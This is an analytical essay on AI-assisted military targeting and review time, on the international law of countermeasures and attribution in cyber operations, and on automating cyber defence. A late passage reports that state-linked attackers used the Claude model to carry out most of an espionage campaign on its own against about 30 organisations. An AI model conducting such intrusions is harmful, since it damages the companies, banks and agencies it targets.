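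Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In a news report republished by Jewish World Review, his spokesman, Timothy Hawkins, said that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on verification. Cooper was describing an advantage over Iran that would be just as attractive against a slow enemy, and Hawkins's account implies that analysts should have more time to check targets. Neither man argued that Iran's conduct entitled American forces to check less.

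Critics say the speed reduces checking in practice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". An earlier Bloomberg report, cited in The Conversation's *Gaza war*, said that an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. This is less concerning if other analysts have already checked the targets carefully.

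On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, and says that press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's role is still unclear. David Petraeus, the retired general, thinks a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but human approval is a weak check if the intelligence is out of date.

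Whatever part Maven played, Iranian speed is a poor explanation for the mistake. The school was on an American target list, according to a Washington Post report cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The school was a fixed site, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. Even if surprise required hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, analysts could have checked the list beforehand.

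### Two hundred targets and a day to review them

Suppose a system proposes 200 targets a day and 10 percent of them are wrong. The army has three analysts who each work eight hours, which gives it 24 hours of review time a day. A 20-minute review catches 80 percent of the errors, and a 7-minute review catches 40 percent. For simplicity, assume that analysts never reject a genuine target.

| Policy | Genuine targets struck | Wrong strikes |
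|---|---|---|
| Strike all 200 without review | 180 | 20 |
| Review all 200 for 7 minutes each | 180 | 12 |
| Review 72 for 20 minutes each, and leave the rest | about 65 | about 1.4 |
| Hire six more analysts and review all 200 for 20 minutes each | 180 | 4 |

In the third row, 24 hours is enough to review 72 targets carefully. About 7.2 of those targets are wrong, and the analysts miss a fifth of these errors, or about 1.4.

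Striking without review is the worst policy in the table. It hits the same 180 genuine targets as quick reviews, makes eight more mistakes, and saves only the analysts' time. The choice between quick and careful reviews is harder. Quick reviews let the army hit about 115 more genuine targets but also lead to between ten and eleven more wrong strikes. If the 115 are launchers about to fire, a commander might defend using quick reviews. If they are junior fighters asleep at home, most of those strikes can wait until an analyst is free.

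The army can also reserve quick reviews for urgent targets. If 20 of the 200 targets are launchers about to fire, quick reviews of those 20 take 140 minutes and leave time for 65 careful reviews of other targets. The army would then make about 2.5 wrong strikes, if errors are equally common in both groups. The enemy's speed justifies a shorter check of the 20 launchers but not of the other 180 targets.

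If the enemy moves faster, more genuine targets escape during careful review. Suppose a third of them get away while an analyst is still checking. The army then hits about 43 instead of 65. But the system is still wrong one time in ten, and the enemy's speed does not make the people it wrongly proposes any more likely to be fighters. If the enemy also hides better and the error rate doubles to 20 percent, striking without review causes 40 mistakes a day, and each careful review prevents twice as many mistakes as before.

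By the same arithmetic, a 20-minute check of all 37,000 of Lavender's names would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over two weeks for 100 analysts working eight-hour days. A proper check probably takes much longer. At two hours a name, 300 analysts would need about a month, and Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. The army would have had time to check the names, but it would have had to decide whom to check first and leave many junior militants alone for weeks. That might have put it at some disadvantage.

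### What would show that the speed was necessary

Most of the evidence that could justify faster targeting is in military records. An army could start with when the system proposed each target, when an analyst approved it and when a weapon hit it, along with any sign of when the target was likely to move. If most targets stayed in place for days, the army had no need to rush those. It could also trace what happened to targets that escaped during a review. If escaped launchers went on to fire at towns, the army could compare the harm from the delay with the mistakes a longer check prevented. It would also have to show that it couldn't have trained more analysts or postponed the less urgent strikes.

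Nobody can make that comparison without counting the mistakes. Officers told the Times that Israel's reviews rarely tried to establish how many civilians a strike had killed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "the biggest risk" is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, whether a human or a machine made it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike gravely harms civilians.

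*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the US military's early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software was introduced. But the number of strikes that Maven assisted is secret, so nobody outside the military can say whether it contributed to the rise. Shabibi also describes a case of real urgency, the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, close to the American troops. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told NPR that they were farm workers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander may have had only moments to decide, but detecting the vehicle quickly did not show him who was inside.

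An army would also have to show that the additional strikes achieved something. American officials value Maven's speed because constant strikes keep Iran from rebuilding its forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The United States hit 13,000 targets within a month. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", and in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. A defender of the campaign could answer that slower strikes would have let Iran fire many more missiles. The Pentagon could test this by counting how many of the 13,000 targets were launchers or other weapons that would have moved or fired during a 20-minute review.

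## Cyber operations: responding when the attacker's identity is uncertain

A government may need weeks to find out who attacked its computers, and may never be sure, whereas it usually knows within hours who fired a missile. Most cyberattacks happen between states that aren't at war, so the law of belligerent reprisals doesn't apply. The wronged state has to rely on countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful but are allowed as a way to press the responsible state to comply with the law.

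### The conditions for a countermeasure

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts have treated most of these conditions as customary law.

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already injured it through a wrongful act. An honest mistake about whether this condition is met does not excuse the responding state, which the International Law Commission (2001) wrote in its draft commentary "acts at its peril". If the countermeasures also breach a duty owed to a third country, that country can still complain of the breach.

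A countermeasure may aim only to make the other state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. It should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. Before acting, the victim must call on the other state to meet its obligations, give notice of the planned countermeasure, and offer to negotiate. In an emergency, the victim may skip the notice and the offer.

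The response must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1978 a tribunal accepted a US order to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles, after France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The order would have cost the French more than the refusal cost Pan Am, but the tribunal also weighed the principle at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against Czechoslovakia for diverting most of the Danube. Hungary had broken their treaty first, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of the river.

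Whatever the other side did, a state's countermeasures may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights, or breach the humanitarian rules against reprisals. The state also may not break into an embassy's files.

A state may respond to a hack by other means, such as suspending a trade agreement. The Commission considered allowing victims to suspend only the obligation that the wrongdoer had broken, but it warned in its draft commentary that this would "place a premium on outrages" that the victim would not, and should not, copy. It dropped that warning from the final version but still rejected the limit. It also noted there that a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. Matching the other side's conduct therefore helps a little, as it does with reprisals.

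Small states may need allies to respond for them, but the Commission left open whether allies are allowed to do so. In 2019, Estonia argued that they are, and France rejected the idea.

### Retorsion and spying

A state that isn't sure who attacked it can still respond with retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over interference in its election. A government may expel diplomats for any reason or none, so expelling the wrong country's diplomats would cause offence but would not break the law.

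International law doesn't clearly forbid espionage either, although a spy may break other rules to gain access. In 2015, after hackers stole the personnel records of millions of American government employees, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said that the United States wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. Clapper didn't need a reciprocity argument, because he didn't think the theft broke any rules.

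An intruder who can read a network can often damage it too. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) identifies May 2023 as the point when the Chinese threat matured. That month, the US government issued a formal warning about Volt Typhoon, a wide-ranging Chinese state-sponsored intrusion. American officials say the hackers got into power, water and transport networks. Because these networks hold few secrets, the officials conclude that the hackers were preparing for sabotage. China denies it. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may be facing ordinary spying or the first stage of an attack, and the law treats the two very differently.

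### A blackout in January

Suppose an intruder cuts the power to 300,000 of the minister's citizens for six hours on a January evening. Nobody dies, and the minister suspects the neighbouring state. A similar attack in Ukraine in December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers, and the Ukrainian government blamed Russia.

The minister needs to say which rule the neighbour broke. One candidate is the ban on coercing another state in its internal affairs, but coercion is hard to show if nobody made a demand. Many governments think such an attack violates sovereignty, but Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty isn't a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. If people had died or transformers had burned, the blackout might have been a use of force, and a grave enough use of force would have allowed force in self-defence. A six-hour blackout without casualties probably falls short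 of that.

The neighbouring state is responsible for the blackout if its own officers caused it, or if a criminal gang caused it on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerating the gang isn't enough to make the blackout the state's act, though the state may have breached a separate duty to stop it.

The minister then has to demand something. The lights are already back on, so the demand would be for compensation, or for the intruders to leave if they still have access. If the neighbour refuses, these are some of the options:

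| Response | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Expel diplomats and publish the evidence | Yes, as retorsion, even if the neighbour is innocent |
| Suspend the neighbour's landing rights under an air treaty | Yes, if the neighbour did it and the cost is in proportion |
| Disable the attackers' server in the neighbour's territory for a time | Probably, on the same conditions |
| Disable a hijacked server in a third country | Not as a countermeasure, if it breaches that country's rights |
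| Cut the power to 300,000 of the neighbour's homes for six hours | Almost certainly not |
| Bomb the hackers' office | Only in self-defence against an armed attack |

The fifth response, which copies the original attack exactly, is among the hardest to defend. A blackout in January endangers people on ventilators at home, and a countermeasure must not violate their rights. Nobody can be sure of restoring the power on time. If the minister argues that the first blackout was a use of force, the second would also be a use of force.

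While an attack is under way, the minister has one other option that doesn't depend on knowing who is behind it. Under a separate article, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if doing so doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. Germany and the Netherlands accept that this can apply to cyber operations. Necessity might excuse disabling the server in the third country for an hour to save the grid, but it wouldn't excuse anything done afterwards to punish the neighbour.

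### What 80 percent certainty means

Suppose a minister responds whenever analysts are 80 percent sure who was responsible for an attack, and the analysts are right in 80 percent of those cases. On average, one response in five, or ten in 50, will hit a state that was not responsible. Any of those ten that would be lawful only against the responsible state is itself a wrongful act. American intelligence agencies use "very likely" for probabilities from 80 to 95 percent.

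Each wrongly accused state then gains a right to take countermeasures against the minister's state. It will have little trouble identifying who acted against it, since the minister was supposed to notify it.

How sure the minister ought to be depends on the stakes. If *b* is the benefit of responding to a guilty state and *c* the harm of responding to an innocent one, responding is worthwhile only if the probability of guilt is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). If *c* is four times *b*, the threshold is 80 percent, and if it is nineteen times *b*, the threshold is 95 percent. For a mild response such as a public protest, *c* may be no larger than *b*, so the threshold may be no higher than 50 percent. This is a good reason to start with retorsion and save countermeasures until the evidence improves. But this is policy advice, and following it would give the minister no legal defence for countermeasures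 against the wrong state.

Staying well calibrated is hard when somebody is trying to mislead the analysts. Say they begin by thinking it 60 percent likely that the neighbour did it and 40 percent likely that it was a third state which would enjoy watching the two quarrel. They then find the neighbour's usual software in the wreckage. It turns up in 90 percent of the neighbour's attacks, and the third state plants it in 30 percent of its own. The chance that the neighbour is guilty rises to

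(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66, or about 82 percent.

The evidence meets the minister's threshold. But if the third state learns that the minister retaliates quickly on this kind of evidence, it has more reason to plant it, which makes the evidence less reliable. If the third state plants it in 60 percent of its attacks, the same find gives a probability of only 0.54 / 0.78, or about 69 percent.

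Early evidence about a cyberattack can point to the wrong culprit. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Baghdad. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software containing traces that pointed to North Korea. Researchers noticed within weeks that the traces were forged, and in 2020 the United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

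The Olympic case also supports the more optimistic view of attribution, since investigators eventually identified the attacker. American prosecutors have charged Russian and Chinese officers by name. Attribution is often possible for a state with good intelligence and some patience, but it is much harder for a small state or for anyone who wants to respond within hours.

### The argument in Washington

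In 2018, the US military gained the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). That year the Pentagon adopted a "defend forward" policy, which Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) describes as confronting threats closer to the source of their operations. In practice that often means working inside foreign networks. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) promised to "deter and, if necessary, punish" people who used cyber tools maliciously. A government can punish hackers with prosecutions and some sanctions, but it can't justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure if the purpose is to punish.

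Timing is a bigger difficulty. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". A countermeasure has to follow a wrongful act, so an operation before a breach needs some other justification. Officials could truthfully answer that China and Russia have been breaking into American networks for years, but they would then have to link each operation to a continuing wrong by the state it targets. Or they could say that the operations break no rule in the first place. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, leaned toward this view in 2020, arguing that states had mostly kept quiet about countless known intrusions and so couldn't all believe that intrusion was illegal.

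Sources disagree about how much the 2026 strategy changes. CSO Online's *Trump’s cyber strategy emphasizes offensive operations, deregulation, AI* (2026) presents it as a break with the past, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier policy. The clearest change is in the role of private companies. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* notes that when the strategy appeared, it was illegal under American law for companies to hack their attackers back. In August the administration moved to let vetted companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups, an idea that Tucker (2026), in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, likens to privateering. The United States may well be responsible for what these companies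 do on its instructions. Because a criminal gang isn't a state, its crimes alone don't entitle anyone to breach obligations owed to the country where its servers are located.

### The argument in Beijing and Moscow

Chinese officials usually deny their own operations and accuse the United States. In 2024 a Chinese government agency claimed that American intelligence had invented Volt Typhoon to win a bigger budget. The next year China's security ministry accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The general complaint about American hacking has some basis, because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had broken into the Chinese company Huawei.

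After Washington's August decision on private companies, American media suggested that the United States was moving closer to Chinese and Russian practice. An expert in *US cyberattack push risks fueling ‘privateer-style’ cyber piracy, disrupts global cyberspace order* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, rejected the comparison. The expert said Washington projects its own conduct onto other countries and invents adversaries to justify militarising cyberspace. This is a fair description of how a bad reciprocity argument works, but it would be more persuasive if the Chinese government admitted to having hackers of its own.

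Russia does much the same. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the Russian state did no hacking, but that patriotic Russians might act on their own initiative to fight people who spoke ill of their country. That comes close to defending the hacking as retaliation without accepting responsibility for it. In June 2022, after the head of US Cyber Command confirmed that the command had run offensive operations in support of Ukraine, Russia's foreign ministry warned that Russia would not leave aggression unanswered.

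### The evidence on continuous operations

The case for defend forward starts from the premise that deterrence fails. Most cyber attacks are too small to justify a war, so nobody believes a threat to start one, but the attacks never stop and the losses add up. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed this argument in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), conclude that a state which waits to be hit will always be behind, so it has to keep its opponents busy protecting their own operations. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States currently has neither the defences nor the credible deterrent to deal with China's hackers. They want it to penalise Chinese operations and also make its own networks more resilient.

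Some evidence suggests that disruption works temporarily. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for a Russian company that had spread propaganda in 2016. In 2020 it disrupted a large criminal network, which later recovered. However, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into several US government departments through a software supplier in 2020, and Volt Typhoon came to light in 2023. Supporters can argue that things would have been worse without disruption, but nobody can test that claim.

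Capacity is another limit. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, says that "the demand far exceeds the supply", according to Otto. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* expresses doubt that Cyber Command can support a war and step up separate disruption campaigns at the same time.

Critics fear that these operations teach opponents to do the same. Iran is the best example. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet program to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and in April 2012 another program erased data at Iran's oil ministry. That August, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran erased the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. According to a leaked NSA document from 2013, Iran had learned from the attack on its own oil industry. Cyber weapons can also be stolen. In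 2017 North Korean hackers used a tool taken from the NSA in an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

The evidence that cyber attacks escalate to war is weaker than the evidence for copying of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, no cyber attack has yet started a war. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected data on cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that rivals mostly responded at a low level or not at all. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found Americans less willing to retaliate with force for a cyber attack than for other attacks that did the same damage.

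But the incident data end before defend forward began, and they leave out whatever governments kept secret. American policy is also blurring the line between cyber operations and armed conflict, which may have helped prevent escalation. The White House says "we will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm", and CPO Magazine reports that the administration broadly regards cyber hostility against critical infrastructure as an act of war. An adversary could hold the United States to the same standard. President Trump said a cyber attack had caused the power cuts during the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, although experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them.

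### When common practice becomes law

Customary law consists of general and consistent practice that states accept as law. If enough states do something openly, claim that it is lawful and meet little objection, it may therefore become lawful. This gives "they do it, so we may" a legitimate use unrelated to punishing a breach.

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, states had not agreed whether a spacecraft could pass over another country without permission. Sputnik crossed dozens of countries, including the United States, and none of them seriously objected. An American defence official told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a favour, because it wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union. Within ten years, a treaty confirmed that all states were free to use outer space.

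Ney's argument about silence is a step towards the same result for cyber intrusions. Newsroom America's *UK General Confirms Offensive Cyber Operations Against Russia, China, Iran* (2026) reports that in November General Sir Rob Magowan, who leads Britain's cyber command, confirmed that Britain runs offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. This is another step, because an open admission is public practice in a way that a secret operation isn't. If Britain also explains why the operations are lawful, and its targets do the same, a rule permitting some of them could emerge.

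That is some way off, because most states still hide what they do. Other governments can't learn from a secret operation what the state behind it thinks the law is, and a denial suggests that the state would rather not defend the operation. China and Russia deny everything, which makes their conduct harder to cite as a precedent. Other states object openly. The African Union took the position in 2024 that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public.

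The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach of that rule by appealing to an exception. So when officials justify an intrusion as a response to Chinese lawbreaking, they strengthen the case that such intrusions are illegal.

Some rules, such as the ban on aggression, can't change this way because they are peremptory norms, which only another norm of the same rank can replace. Where a new custom could form, one that gave a government the right to plant software in foreign power grids would give every other government that right too. This would be a greater risk for the United States than for most countries because it has more networks to lose.

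### AI and the speed of defence

AI has strengthened the argument from necessity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped attackers who were using its model Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

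Models have improved since. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by July 2026 researchers had found AI in use from the search for security flaws to parts of the intrusions themselves. According to Newsroom America, Google in November described a criminal attack carried out with no human in the loop.

These tools may make attribution harder. Investigators have often drawn clues from a group's working hours and its members' habits, but AI attackers, as Google put it, "don't eat, sleep, or get tired". Google's investigators found notes in Russian and signs that the operator had targeted French websites. Neither finding shows that a government was involved, and someone who isn't Russian could have written the notes. Anthropic could investigate the attackers who used its model because they were using its service, but a group that runs a downloaded model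 on its own computers leaves no record of that use with a supplier.

The US military is responding by automating too. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has mapped out a whole cyber protection team made up of AI agents. Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026) reports that Cyber Command asked for $5 million for an AI programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million the year after. Cyber Command wrote in its budget documents that it must respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Robert Work's exemption of cyber warfare from his 2016 promise of restraint rested on the same reasoning.

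The argument is strong when software acts only on a state's own networks. If an automated intruder can reach the grid's controls in ten minutes and the engineer on duty needs thirty to confirm an alarm, software has to isolate the affected computers by itself. It makes no difference who the intruder was, and a false alarm inconveniences the utility but gives nobody abroad grounds for complaint.

Once the software has isolated the computers, the minister gains little by retaliating in ten minutes instead of three weeks, and analysts lose time they could have used to identify the attacker. If each identification is 80 percent likely to be correct, the chance that ten automatic responses would all hit the right state is only about 11 percent. If a wrongly accused state has also automated its retaliation, the two systems could trade several rounds of attacks before anyone asked for an explanation.

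The decision is difficult when the minister's software can't block an attack from inside, and the attack will continue until somebody disables a server abroad. The rule on urgent countermeasures lets a state skip the notice, and the plea of necessity may let it act before it knows who is responsible. But the server could be a hospital's hijacked computer, and disabling it might do more harm than the attack. A government that wants software to decide would have to settle in advance which kinds of machine the software may disable and for how long, and keep someone on duty who can reverse the decision.
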